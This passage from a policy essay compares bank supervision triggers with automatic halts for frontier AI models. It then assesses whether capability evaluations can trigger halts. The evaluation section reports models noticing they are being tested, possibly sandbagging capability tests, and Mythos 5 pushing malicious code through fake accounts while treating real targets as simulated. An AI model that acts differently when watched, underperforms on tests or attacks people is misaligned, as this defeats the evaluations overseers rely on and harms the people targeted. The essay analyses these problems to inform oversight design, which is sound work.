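- 270 failed, and every one of them cost the insurance fund money.
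- 223 were still undercapitalised or on the FDIC's list of problem banks when the period ended.
- 46 merged or closed with little or no loss to the fund.
- 30 recovered.

Another 25 banks failed without ever entering those categories. The median loss was 27.7% of assets at banks that had gone through the required steps and 29.1% at those that hadn't. After adjusting for the banks' condition, GAO estimated that going through the steps reduced losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, though the difference could be due to chance. This comparison is weak evidence about the law as a whole, because all of these banks operated under it, and the 25 tended to be larger and may have had more capital but less cash and less stable funding than the others.

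The steps often came too late to change anything. Nearly half of the banks that failed had been undercapitalised for two quarters or less. Of the 270 banks, 108 were already in one of the two lowest categories when the law first applied to them.

Of 252 failed banks, 82.5% had been on a supervisor's watch list in the two years before they failed, typically for 631 days. But GAO found that half of the 60 banks it examined that failed between January 2008 and June 2009 had received no enforcement action, even an informal one, until their last 180 days. That share dropped to about 22% for later failures. Most of the delay GAO documented therefore came before banks reached the capital triggers, when supervisors could still choose whether to act. The Federal Reserve OIG (2011), the central bank's internal watchdog, found that supervisors generally followed the rules once banks reached the triggers.

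### Earlier closures, larger losses

The best before-and-after comparison is Balla, Mazur and colleagues' *A Comparison of Small Bank Failures and FDIC Losses* (2017). It leaves out large banks, which the government might have rescued, and new banks, which are unusually risky.

| | 1986–92 | 2007–13 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Banks at the start | 12,556 | 6,532 |
| Banks that failed | 774 (6.2%) | 300 (4.6%) |
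| Average recorded capital in the quarter before failure, as a share of assets | −2.0% | 1.4% |
| Average loss to the insurance fund, as a share of assets minus any recorded capital | 21.0% | 26.3% |

The clearest sign that the law worked as Congress intended is that supervisors closed the later banks when their capital was near the 2% line, instead of waiting for a recorded deficit. But this gained the fund only 3.4% of a bank's assets, far less than the 15% to 25% of recorded value typically lost when a failed bank's assets were sold.

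A bank might have recorded assets of $100 million that would sell for only $80 million. If the supervisor closes it when its recorded capital is 1.4%, the bank owes $98.6 million and the deposit insurance fund loses $18.6 million. If the supervisor waits until recorded capital is −2%, the bank owes $102 million and the fund loses $22 million. To avoid any loss, the supervisor would have to close the bank while its recorded capital was still 20%, four times the minimum leverage ratio for a well-capitalised bank.

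### How much did the remaining delay cost?

*When time is not on our side* (Cole and White, 2017) estimated what the fund would have saved if supervisors had used a more realistic measure of capital. Cole and White studied 433 commercial banks that failed between 2007 and 2014. One measure they favour adds a bank's reserves for bad loans to its capital, then subtracts all the loans and other assets on which borrowers have stopped paying. A bank with assets of 100, capital of 5, reserves of 2 and bad loans of 6 has an ordinary capital ratio of 5% and an adjusted ratio of (5 + 2 − 6) / 100 = 1%.

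By measures like this, the banks fell below the 2% floor an average of 12 to 18 months before supervisors closed them. Cole and White estimate that the delay cost up to $18.5 billion, or 37% of the fund's estimated losses of $49.8 billion.

This is an upper estimate. Subtracting the full amount of a bad loan treats it as worthless, though a lender can usually recover something by selling the property behind it. The sample also contains only banks that failed, so the estimate omits the cost of closing banks that would have dropped below 2% and then recovered. Closing hundreds of banks a year earlier would also have put more of their assets up for sale in the middle of the crisis, when buyers were scarce.

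Even so, the result compares well with the 1980s. In the CBO's study of thrifts, the wait averaged 38 months and accounted for about half of the cost. The comparison is rough because the two studies define insolvency differently and cover different kinds of lender. But together with the recorded capital in Balla and colleagues' data, it suggests that supervisors still waited after 1991, though for less time. On Cole and White's figures, at least 63% of the later losses would have occurred without any delay.

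### Why recorded capital falls late

A bank's capital drops only when somebody records a loss, and the bank's managers usually decide when to record it. Peek and Rosengren found that troubled banks in New England often added to their loss reserves only after an examination forced them to. By then, the share of bad loans had been rising for some time.

Managers can hide a bad loan by recording interest that the borrower hasn't paid. If a borrower stops paying 8% interest on a $10 million loan, the bank can list the $800,000 due that year as income it expects to receive, and the loan still looks healthy. Balla and colleagues found that banks with a lot of uncollected interest at the start of each crisis were more likely to fail and cost the fund more when they did. In the later crisis, an increase of one standard deviation in this measure (a typical difference between banks) was associated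 with an extra loss of 5.1% of assets.

Supervisors can order a bank to write down its loans, but doing so lowers its capital and may start the 90 days. A supervisor who would rather not close the bank therefore has a reason not to examine its loans closely. During the financial crisis, supervisors were less likely to close or severely discipline banks that were slow to recognise expected losses. Some supervisors may not have realised how weak these banks were, but there is evidence that others used the unclear accounts as an excuse to wait.

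### IndyMac's backdated capital

IndyMac was a California thrift with about $32 billion in assets. It specialised in mortgages for borrowers who didn't fully document their income. When investors stopped buying such loans in 2007, IndyMac was left holding many of them. Its supervisor was the Office of Thrift Supervision, which Congress had created in 1989 to replace the Bank Board.

In May 2008, IndyMac was about to report its results for the quarter ending 31 March. Its auditors wanted changes that would have pushed its total capital ratio just below 10%, the minimum for the top category. IndyMac's parent company was putting in $18 million that month. Darrel Dochow, who ran the supervisor's western region, let the thrift count this money as if it had arrived by the end of March, and IndyMac stayed in the top category.

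The $18 million was less than 0.06% of IndyMac's assets, but if the bank had lost its well-capitalised status, it would have needed the FDIC's permission to take the brokered deposits it relied on. It would also have had to tell the public about the downgrade, which could have frightened its other depositors.

The delay lasted about two months. In late June, Senator Charles Schumer published a letter questioning whether IndyMac could survive, and over the next 11 days customers withdrew more than $1 billion. On 7 July IndyMac announced that it was no longer well capitalised, and on 11 July its supervisor closed it. The failure cost the insurance fund more than $10 billion.

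The Treasury Department's inspector general revealed the backdating that December and found that the agency had allowed similar entries at other thrifts. Dochow lost his post. In the 1980s he had been a senior official at the Bank Board when it took oversight of Lincoln Savings away from the San Francisco examiners who wanted to seize it. Congress abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision in its reforms after the crisis.

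The backdating probably added little to the loss, since IndyMac had made most of its bad loans long before. An accurate figure would only have moved the bank from the first category to the second, which doesn't require closure. But the case shows how easily a supervisor can avoid triggering a rule without breaking it. Dochow changed the figure that was measured against the 10% threshold. He needed the bank's cooperation to do this, and he left a record that an inspector general could find. A developer that tests its own models could change a result without anyone else's cooperation.

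### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 without ever leaving the top category. It held deposits for technology start-ups and tripled in size in three years, as a memo from the consultancy Federal Financial Analytics (2023) noted. By the end of 2022 it had about $210 billion in assets. The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds while interest rates were very low. The law professor Anna Gelpern, in *Silicon Rhymes with Savings and Loan (and It's a Ratchet)*, described it as "a bond fund grafted onto a smaller loan book".

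When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value for the same reason that the thrifts' home loans had 40 years earlier. A bank that intends to hold a bond until it matures may record it at its original cost. By the end of 2022, the bonds that Silicon Valley Bank recorded this way were worth about $15 billion less than their recorded value, and the bank's equity was about $16 billion. Its reported leverage ratio was about 8%, above the 5% needed for the top category. With the $15 billion loss included, it would have had roughly $1 billion of equity and $195 billion of assets, a ratio of 0.5%, which is well inside the lowest category.

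The reported figure had some basis. A bank that pays depositors very little earns more from their deposits when interest rates rise, and Silicon Valley Bank could have held its bonds to maturity if its customers had stayed. But more than 90% of its deposits were above the insurance limit, which gave those customers a strong reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

On 8 March the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds and wanted to raise over $2 billion in new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and asked for about $100 billion more. California closed the bank on the morning of 10 March. A 90-day deadline doesn't help when a bank can lose most of its deposits in two days.

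Human judgment did not do much better than the capital ratio. Federal Financial Analytics complained that supervisors are "consistently too late with too little". The Federal Reserve's review found that its examiners had 31 unresolved criticisms of the bank when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. The examiners had lowered the bank's overall rating in 2022 but had not forced it to reduce its exposure to interest rates.

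A trigger based on the market value of bonds would have flagged Silicon Valley Bank months earlier, but it would also have flagged banks that did not fail. American banks together had about $620 billion of unrecorded losses on their bonds at the end of 2022, and nearly all of them survived.

### Did the law prevent failures instead?

Defenders of the 1991 law can argue that its main benefit came before any bank reached a trigger. FDIC officials told GAO that banks often hold extra capital to stay clear of mandatory action. If so, a study of failed banks would not measure that benefit.

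Balla and colleagues' data support this. Their statistical model, built from the 1986–92 crisis, predicts that if the banks of 2006 had faced the milder economic shocks of those years, 3.6% would have failed, compared with 6.1% of the banks of 1985. Although the later banks had lent far more to property developers, they were sturdier, mainly because their capital was 2.2 percentage points higher.

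Multiplying the failure rate by the average loss gives an expected cost per bank of about 1.3% of assets in the first crisis (6.2% × 21.0%) and 1.2% in the second (4.6% × 26.3%). This calculation ignores differences in bank size. The cost was roughly the same even though the economy was much worse in the second crisis, when national unemployment reached 10%, compared with 7.8% in the first.

The law was only partly responsible for the rise in banks' capital, because the Basel accord and the recovery of the 1990s also contributed. Government rescue programmes helped some banks through the later crisis.

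The property slump may also explain why each failure cost more, but the evidence conflicts. Applying the harsher shocks of 2007–13 to the model built from the earlier crisis raises the average loss from 19% to 26%, which is more than the difference between the estimates for the two periods. Applying milder shocks to the model built from the later crisis reduces the loss only from 25% to 23%. Balla and colleagues concluded that they couldn't say how much the economy contributed.

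Higher losses per failure could be a side effect of success. If extra capital saves the banks with small problems, those that still fail will be the worst cases. In 1986–92 a substantial share of failures cost the fund less than 10% of assets, but this was no longer true in 2007–13. We would expect this change if the mildest cases had stopped failing, though a deeper slump would have had a similar effect.

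Nobody can know how supervisors would have handled the crisis of 2007 without the law, but they kept closing banks when the insurance fund was empty, which suggests that the law helped. In the 1980s, an empty fund was one of the main reasons for leaving insolvent thrifts open. The bank insurance fund was $20.8 billion in deficit at the end of 2009, yet supervisors closed 157 banks in 2010, the most in any year since the savings and loan crisis. The law wasn't the only difference, because the FDIC could raise money from healthy banks more easily than the thrift fund could. But the law also gave state officials, who often face heavy pressure to keep a local bank open, a federal rule to point to, which supervisors told GAO was one of the regime's main benefits. They also said that the 90-day notice gave buyers time to inspect a failing bank, which led to higher bids.

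Supervisors were still under pressure to wait. Gropp, Ongena and colleagues found that forbearance, or letting troubled banks stay open, varied between regions in 2008 and 2009 and was greater for state-chartered banks. Regions with more forbearance lost fewer firms and jobs during the crisis, but regions with less had faster growth in productivity, employment and wages afterwards. A supervisor who waits can therefore point to jobs saved, while the benefits of closing a bank come later and go to people who don't know that the supervisor's decision helped them.

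### Proposals for earlier triggers

GAO recommended that supervisors consider another trigger besides capital. Of the 29 experts it surveyed, 23 wanted to change the regime. The three options they favoured most were to build a bank's riskiness into the categories, to raise the capital ratios, and to add a trigger such as the quality of a bank's loans.

Paul Kupiec, in *Fixing prompt corrective action* (2016), proposed replacing the capital ratios with the measure that subtracts bad loans, and Cole and White proposed the same a year later. In 2017 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have ordered a study of the idea, but the bill never became law. The measure would have been useful in 2008 but not in 2023, because Silicon Valley Bank's problem was safe bonds that lost value when interest rates rose. In another memo, Federal Financial Analytics (2023) recalled its proposal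 for a trigger based on unrealised losses, and argued that supervisors could add such thresholds without a new law.

Each of these triggers fits a past crisis. GAO tried to avoid this by combining several warning signs, including earnings, bad loans, cash and concentration of lending. For early 2008, its model estimated an average 20% chance of failure within a year for banks that later failed without triggering the law, compared with 3% for healthy banks. No supervisor could close a bank over a 20% chance of failure, but that might be enough to stop its dividends or growth.

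Recent policy has mostly become less strict. Besides loosening the leverage ratio for small banks, the FDIC and the OCC proposed in October 2025 letting examiners label a practice unsafe only if it had materially harmed a bank's finances or was likely to. Economists still disagree about whether supervision is too weak or too strict. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Verner, 2026) cites both complaints about forbearance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's opposite complaint that supervisors restrict lending too much.

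Supporters of the 2025 proposal say that examiners spend too much time on paperwork and should concentrate on financial risks. Silicon Valley Bank's 31 unresolved criticisms give this view some support, since a long list can obscure the one item that matters. But if examiners must show likely financial harm before they act, they may have to wait longer when a bank's problems haven't yet appeared in its accounts. GAO found that examiners already waited too long at that stage.

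## When does an automatic trigger do better than human judgement?

An automatic trigger halts a model whatever anyone argues, but it depends on a measurement that may be wrong. Someone who decides case by case can use everything else they know about the model, but pressure from their employer or customers, or their own hopes, can bias them towards keeping it running. Which works better depends on how accurate the measurement is, how strong the pressure is, and how much worse it is to miss a dangerous model than to halt a safe one.

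### An example with 100 models

Suppose developers build 100 models, 10 of which are dangerous (the figures are invented). A test flags 8 of the dangerous models and 9 of the 90 safe ones. Under an automatic rule, the developers halt all 17.

Now suppose that a person reviews each alarm before anyone halts anything. This person knows more than the test measures and correctly clears 8 of the 9 false alarms. But they are also under pressure to let profitable models continue, so they clear 4 of the 8 true alarms too. If missing a dangerous model costs X and halting a safe one costs C, the results are:

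| | Dangerous models missed | Safe models halted | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic rule | 2 | 9 | 2X + 9C |
| Decision-maker under pressure | 6 | 1 | 6X + C |
| No halts at all | 10 | 0 | 10X |

The decision-maker makes 8 fewer needless halts than the rule but misses 4 more dangerous models. The rule is therefore better when 4X is greater than 8C, that is, when X is greater than 2C. The decision-maker does best when X is between a quarter of C and 2C. Below that range, it would be best never to halt.

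The decision-maker gets 12 of the 17 alarms right, and the rule gets only 8. So a company could truthfully report that its reviewers are more accurate than its test, even if the public would be safer with the test alone.

### Accuracy and pressure

The two methods give different results only when the decision-maker clears an alarm. The rule does better if X is greater than the number of false alarms cleared divided by the number of true alarms cleared. The table changes one feature of the example at a time. In all but the last two rows, the decision-maker clears an average of eight-ninths of the false alarms and half of the true ones.

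| What changes | False alarms cleared | True alarms cleared | The rule is better when |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 8 | 4 | X > 2C |
| The test flags 3 safe models instead of 9 | 2.7 | 4 | X > 0.7C |
| The test flags 18 safe models | 16 | 4 | X > 4C |
| The test flags only 4 of the 10 dangerous models | 8 | 2 | X > 4C |
| Only 1 of the 100 models is dangerous | 8.8 | 0.4 | X > 22C |
| Stronger pressure | 8 | 7 | X > 1.1C |
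| Weaker pressure | 8 | 1 | X > 8C |

Making dangerous models rarer has the largest effect. If only one model in 100 is dangerous, nearly all alarms are false, even though the test is just as accurate. An automatic halt therefore makes more sense for models that already look close to a threshold than for every model a company trains.

A more expensive halt makes careful judgement more valuable but also less likely, because the decision-maker will be under more pressure to clear alarms. Suppose X is 3C, so the rule is better. If the cost of halting doubles, X is only 1.5 times the new cost, and judgement becomes better. But if the added pressure leads the decision-maker to clear 7 true alarms instead of 4, the cutoff falls to 1.1 times the new cost, and the rule is better again.

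### How much worse is a miss than a needless halt?

One quarter without growth would have cost Anthropic about $5.4 billion, according to the earlier estimate based on its 2026 revenue. That figure can be used for C, although a full estimate would also include what customers and the public lose when a useful model is delayed. OpenAI's policy sets the threshold for severe harm at hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

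A missed model won't necessarily cause that harm. If a miss has a 10% chance of causing $200 billion of damage, X is $20 billion, or 3.7 times C, and the automatic rule does better in the original example. If the chance is 1%, X is $2 billion, less than half of C, and judgement does better. People who disagree about whether halts should be automatic may mostly disagree about this probability.

The company will also calculate the cost of a miss differently from the public. If it would bear only a tenth of the $20 billion, it will count $2 billion and prefer to keep its discretion. It might accept a rule in advance in return for trust, but because of time inconsistency, it would later have a reason to escape the rule.

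An automatic rule also has little value if the company can influence the measurement, even if it has given up the power to ignore an alarm. Suppose the developers adjust the test so that 4 of the 8 true alarms never sound, but the 9 false ones still do. The rule's total loss is then 6X + 9C, which is worse than the decision-maker's 6X + C however large X is. IndyMac's supervisor did something similar when he let the bank backdate its capital.

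### When should a supervisor wait?

*Forbearance and Prompt Corrective Action* (Kocherlakota and Shim, 2007) makes a case for leaving some failing banks open. In its model, banks lend to people who pledge collateral, such as a house. If property prices collapse, a borrower can abandon the house and keep the project the loan funded. The project may still be worth finishing, but the bank can't collect on the loan, so either taxpayers cover the depositors or the supervisor shuts the project down and recovers what it can.

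Suppose a loan of 100 funds a project that grows by 20% a year and is worth 144 after two years. If the collateral holds its value, the bank can collect the full 144. If it collapses, the bank can collect up to 100 by liquidating the project, but anything liquidated early stops growing. The best policy depends on how likely a collapse was from the start:

| Chance of a collapse each year | Average repayment if nobody ever liquidates | Best policy |
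| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.9² × 144 = 117 | Never liquidate |
| 20% | 0.8² × 144 = 92 | Liquidate only after a collapse in the second year, when there is no more growth to lose |
| 30% | 0.7² × 144 = 71 | Begin liquidating as soon as the collateral collapses |

At 10%, the average repayment is more than the 100 lent, so taxpayers can charge enough in good times to pay for the bad ones. At 30% they can't, and they would refuse to insure the deposits unless the supervisor promised to act quickly. A supervisor should therefore be patient after a rare, surprising shock and strict after a predictable one.

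This result supports discretion less than it first appears to. The supervisor in the model sets its policy before anything goes wrong and then follows it, so the result supports a rule with planned exceptions over a decision made during a crisis. The model's banks also can't gamble with the extra time, so it leaves out the main lesson of the thrift crisis. Kocherlakota and Shim describe earlier work by Shim in which bankers secretly choose how much effort to make. In that model, the supervisor should act promptly but partly at random, closing some weak banks and rescuing others, or else close part of each bank. Random closure would be very hard to defend to the owners of the banks that were closed.

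Kocherlakota and Shim suggest that Japan's lenient supervisors may have followed the best policy after land prices fell in the early 1990s. Whether they did depends on how likely the fall had seemed beforehand, which is hard to check. Japan introduced a version of prompt corrective action in 1998, with lower capital thresholds than the American one, and its supervisors remained reluctant to close banks.

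For AI developers, the closest thing to a rare shock would be a newly discovered attack that suddenly defeated everyone's safeguards. It might then be reasonable to wait before halting models already in use, if the harm in the meantime was likely to be small. Crossing a published threshold is different because the developer was trying to make the model more capable, knew where the threshold was, and could have prepared.

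Another argument for waiting is the risk of panic. Morrison and White argue in *Reputational contagion and optimal regulatory forbearance* (2013) that one bank's failure can make depositors doubt the supervisor's competence and withdraw money from unconnected banks it oversees. It can therefore be best for the supervisor to keep the failing bank open, but only in secret. The 2010 version of the paper finds that a public bailout does not stop the panic unless the government adds another measure, such as more deposit insurance.

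I don't think this argument applies well to AI. A run can destroy a sound bank, but customers who lose confidence in a developer don't make its other models more dangerous. The secrecy is also a problem, since a supervisor protecting a friend's bank would want the same power to act unseen. Morrison and White acknowledge that although transparency makes a panic harder to stop, it makes people more confident before a crisis.

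### Credit Suisse's bonds

The Swiss bank Credit Suisse had issued about 16.5 billion Swiss francs of "AT1" bonds, which are designed to absorb losses in a crisis. The bonds had both kinds of trigger. The mechanical one was a capital ratio of 7%. The other was a "viability event", which included the bank receiving extraordinary government support, according to the Swiss bank supervisor FINMA (2023).

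Credit Suisse's mechanical trigger, which was tied to its capital ratio, never fired. According to the Swiss National Bank's *Financial Stability Report 2023*, clients withdrew a net 111 billion francs of assets in the last quarter of 2022, and the share price fell by more than 30% on 15 March 2023. But the capital ratio was still about 14% in mid-March, as finews.asia's *AT1 Drama* reported, because it didn't measure the cash and trust that the bank was losing.

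On 19 March, officials arranged for UBS to take over its rival Credit Suisse, and FINMA ordered Credit Suisse to write off all the AT1 bonds. The government amended an emergency ordinance the same day to authorise the order. The bondholders lost everything, while shareholders, who would normally lose their money first, kept about a third of their investment. About 3,000 bondholders went to court.

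On 1 October 2025, Switzerland's Federal Administrative Court revoked the order. It found that no viability event had occurred, because Credit Suisse met its capital requirements and the government had helped it with cash, not capital (*Unlawful write-off of AT1 capital instruments*, 2025). The court also found the new clause in the emergency ordinance unconstitutional. It did not decide whether the bondholders should get their bonds back.

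FINMA (2025) said it would appeal to the Federal Supreme Court. The case was still pending in October 2026, according to Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026). The Supreme Court had just upheld the government's cancellation of Credit Suisse bankers' bonuses and criticised the lower court for reading the law too narrowly, so it may also overturn the ruling in the bondholders' favour.

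Officials could respond to a danger that the capital ratio had missed, which is the best argument for keeping some discretion. But they acted only at the last moment. The Swiss National Bank concluded that the bonds absorbed losses "only as the point of non-viability was imminent" (Swissinfo, *Swiss National Bank wants more resilience after Credit Suisse crash*). And because the officials relied on a disputed clause and a rule written that day, it was still unclear more than three years later whether they had acted lawfully. A body that may need to halt a model on grounds other than a test score should have that power in writing beforehand.

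FINMA had also used its discretion to make one of the bank's capital ratios less informative. In 2017 it granted Credit Suisse's parent company an exemption, called a regulatory filter, that cancelled the effect of a coming change in how the company had to value its subsidiaries. FINMA expected the filter to add about 8 billion francs to reported capital, but it added 15.3 billion when the bank first applied it in 2019. Without the filter, the parent's ratio would have fallen from 10% to 5% by the third quarter of 2022, well below the minimum, according to the Swiss Parliamentary Investigation Committee's *Conduct of federal authorities in the context of the Credit Suisse crisis* (2024).

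The bonds' trigger was based on a different ratio, which covered the whole group, so removing the filter would not have set it off. But without the filter, FINMA would have had to order the bank to put more capital into the parent company sooner. The committee found the filter lawful but inappropriate.

FINMA's choices may also have made other supervisors' threats less credible. It had prepared a plan that would have wiped out shareholders and converted other debt, but chose the takeover instead. According to a Bank for International Settlements study described in Central Banking's *Credit Suisse’s AT1 loss hurt regulatory credibility*, investors now doubt that supervisors will enforce such plans, and so put less pressure on weak banks. If a leading AI developer waived a halt that it had promised, people would probably trust other developers' promises less.

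### China's stock market circuit breaker

On 1 January 2016, China introduced an automatic trigger for its stock markets. If an index of large companies rose or fell by 5%, trading stopped for 15 minutes. If the move reached 7%, the markets closed for the day. The rule closed them early on two of its first four trading days. BOFIT (2016), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, reported that on the second day, 7 January, trading ended half an hour after it began. That half hour included the 15-minute pause.

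The regulator suspended the rule that evening. Its spokesman said the "negative effects of the mechanism are larger than positive effects", according to China Daily (2016).

The problem was probably that investors could anticipate the trigger. Once prices had fallen by 4%, anyone who wanted to sell had a reason to do so before trading stopped, and those sales pushed prices closer to the limit. After the first pause, a further fall of only 2 percentage points would stop trading for the rest of the day. The breaker wasn't the only cause of the slump, since Chinese shares fell further that month without it. American exchanges use thresholds of 7%, 13% and 20%, which leave more room between steps. They halted trading four times in March 2020, and regulators kept the rule.

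A capability threshold could cause a similar rush. A developer that expects to fail next month's test might release its model this month, or finish a training run early. Unannounced tests would make this harder, as would a rule that also covers models released shortly before the test.

### The deficit targets of 1985

In December 1985, the US Congress tried to bind itself with the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which set limits on the federal deficit that fell from $171.9 billion in 1986 to zero in 1991. A forecast deficit more than $10 billion over the limit would trigger automatic cuts across a wide range of programmes. Supporters hoped the threat of these crude cuts would force Congress and the president to agree on better ones.

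The original deficit limits lasted less than two years. In 1986 the Supreme Court struck down the provision letting the head of Congress's audit office determine the cuts. Congress repaired the law in September 1987 by giving that job to the president's budget office, but also raised the 1988 limit from $108 billion to $144 billion and postponed the deadline for a balanced budget to 1993. By 1990 the economy was slowing, and the revised law would have required cuts of about $85 billion. Congress replaced the deficit limits with caps on spending and a requirement to pay for new tax cuts and benefits.

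The measurement was also easy to manipulate. The law relied on a forecast made around the start of each financial year, so officials could comply by assuming strong growth, and nobody had to make further cuts if the deficit turned out larger. In 1990 the deficit reached $221 billion, compared with a revised limit of $100 billion. The targets may still have helped reduce the deficit, which fell from about 5% of national income in 1985 to under 3% in 1989, though a growing economy also helped.

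Congress could change the targets as easily as it had set them, much as an AI developer can amend its own policy. The penalty also grew with the size of the miss, until imposing it seemed worse than dropping the rule. A trigger that starts with a small step should be easier to keep in force.

Prompt corrective action has lasted much longer than either of these rules. One reason may be that it usually affects one bank at a time, while the circuit breaker stopped every investor and the deficit cuts threatened most of the government at once. If that's right, a rule that halts a single company's model will probably survive its first use more easily than one that halts the whole industry. But a company halted alone would be at a greater disadvantage to its rivals.

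### Between a fixed rule and free judgement

Most practical designs make the halt automatic but let someone lift it. They differ in who can lift it, what they have to show first, and what happens if nobody acts.

Under **a halt by default with a public override**, the developer must stop when the test flags a model, unless a named person publishes reasons for continuing. In the example with 100 models, suppose having to give reasons makes the decision-maker more careful, so that they clear 1 true alarm instead of 4, and 6 false alarms instead of 8. They then miss 3 dangerous models and halt 3 safe ones, for a total loss of 3X + 3C. This is better than free judgement if X is more than about 0.7C, and better than the automatic rule if X is less than 6C, so it is a good choice for anyone unsure how large X is.

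The benefit of publishing reasons for overriding a trigger depends on whether doing so changes decisions. If overrides become routine, the reasons may turn into stock phrases. The developer may also have to withhold details that would help attackers, and readers can't judge an argument without its main evidence. Publishing a forecast with each override, such as the chance of a serious incident within six months, would help because people could later compare it with what happened.

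If an outsider who doesn't profit from the model holds the override, they should clear fewer true alarms but may know less about the model. If they clear 4 of the 9 false alarms and none of the true ones, the total loss is 2X + 5C. This is always lower than under the automatic rule, and it is lower than under the public override when X exceeds 2C.

Outsiders have biases of their own. If the public would blame them for a disaster but never notice a needless halt, they may refuse every request, which is the same as having no override. If they depend on the developer for all their information, they may approve every request. FINMA was an outsider, yet it granted Credit Suisse the filter. In its annual report for 2024, it acknowledged the criticism that the filter was "unlimited in terms of time and amount" (FINMA). An outsider's permission should therefore have an end date and a limit. For a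 model, the limit could be a maximum number of users or a ban on further training.

Making a halt expire unless somebody renews it reduces the cost of false alarms. Suppose a year-long halt costs C, and an automatic halt instead lasts three months while staff run better tests. If the halts then lapse for all 9 false alarms and the reviewer renews them for all 8 dangerous models, the total cost is about 2X + 2.25C, compared with 2X + 9C for the original rule. But if pressure leads the reviewer to let 4 of the dangerous models continue, the total is about 6X + 2.25C, which is slightly worse than free judgement unless the three months made those models safer.

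Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model in research is a short automatic halt. Its weakness is that the model goes into use if nobody objects in time.

Prompt corrective action reverses that default, because a supervisor's permission to keep a critically weak bank open expires after 90 days. A developer could use both defaults in sequence. A first alarm would trigger a short halt that ends automatically unless further tests confirm the danger or are inconclusive. In either of those cases, the model would stay halted until an outsider approved its use, and that approval would expire after a few months. The developer would lose only weeks to most false alarms, and a busy or reluctant reviewer could not let a dangerous model continue by doing nothing.

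## Can dangerous capabilities be measured well enough to trigger a halt?

Evaluations are probably good enough to trigger a short halt for more testing, but too uncertain to be the only basis for starting or ending a long one. A developer can usually tell when a model is far below a capability threshold. Near the threshold, testing produces ranges and arguments, and someone has to judge whether the model has crossed it. Training compute and other simple measures are easier to automate, but they correlate only loosely with danger.

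### Capital ratios and evaluations as triggers

| | Capital ratio | Evaluation of a dangerous capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who produces it | The bank, under common accounting rules; auditors and examiners check it | The developer, with tests it chooses; sometimes outside testers as well |
| How often | Every quarter | Usually before a release |
| How precisely | To a fraction of a percentage point, though recorded values may be wrong | Often as a range or a verdict in words |
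| Who can adjust it | Managers, by delaying losses; supervisors, by changing rules | The developer, by changing the test, the effort or the threshold |

Outside testers still depend on the developer. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that part of METR's confidence in its GPT-5 evaluation results came from OpenAI's answers to a checklist of assurances. Testing at release also comes too late to prevent harm from earlier internal use. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) argues that periodic assessments of a whole company look much more promising for judging misalignment.

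The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of capability, but the scores are imprecise. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0, with a range of 151.5 to 158.4, and GPT-5.2 a score of 152.0, with a range of 149.0 to 157.0. A rule that halted models scoring above 155 would let both continue, although either model's true score might be above 155.

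A bank's capital ratio is more precise than the result of a dangerous-capability test, but it can be less accurate. Silicon Valley Bank reported a ratio of about 8% when counting the losses on its bonds would have reduced it to 0.5%. Outsiders could calculate the lower figure from the bank's published accounts, but they usually can't recalculate a test result for a model they have never used.

### Tests that are too easy or too familiar

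Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which doesn't show how much more it could do. This matters little if the hardest tasks are about as hard as what a model must do to cross the threshold. If they are much easier, every new model gets full marks and the developer learns only that it can't rule the danger out. Anthropic had this problem with its quick biology tests.

A model can also score well because its training data contained the answers, so OpenAI gave Astra a second test based on newer flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. These flaws became public between June and August 2026. Later models' training data may include them, so this test will also go out of date. It also has only 20 tasks, which give a rough estimate. If a model solved 10 of them, its true success rate on similar tasks could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

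A developer can keep a test secret to make it last longer, but then outsiders can't judge whether it is any good.

### Effort, and models that recognise tests

Tests that are too easy or have leaked mostly cause false alarms. A developer can also miss a real danger by not trying hard enough to draw out the dangerous ability. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, a summary of the British government's tests of more than 30 systems, notes that scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps) remains a key factor in what the best systems can do.

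Measured capability also depends on the number of attempts allowed. A model that succeeds at a task 5% of the time has a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts. Whether it "can" do the task depends on whether an attacker could make 50 attempts and recognise a successful one.

A developer that must halt at a certain score has a reason not to test too hard. OpenAI didn't hold back in this way with Astra, and published scores for the version it gives approved defenders, which is less restricted than the ordinary product. A rule could require a minimum amount of testing effort, or have outsiders do the testing. It would also have to cover older models, because better scaffolding can take a model over a threshold without any change to its weights.

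Models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The model may not have behaved differently as a result, but the possibility makes good results harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagreed about why newer models had behaved better than Mythos 5 in one set of tests. The newer models might have had better training, or they might have noticed the test.

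A developer deciding whether to halt can rely more on a failed behaviour test than on a passed one, because a failure is easier to interpret. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that the real people it was attacking were part of a simulation. The paper advises evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when a model thinks the situation is unreal.

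The equivalent worry for capability thresholds is that a model might deliberately do badly on the tests. METR had an AI system review GPT-5's written reasoning and concluded that the model was probably not doing this. That check works only if a model's written reasoning reflects what it is doing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may have stronger hidden capabilities, and may recognise tests more often, than the company believes.

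### Thresholds written in words

Developers usually define a threshold by what a person could do with the model's help, such as making a biological weapon with only basic training. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a direct test in which novices attempt a simulation of the main steps, some with the model and some without it, and researchers compare how often each group succeeds.

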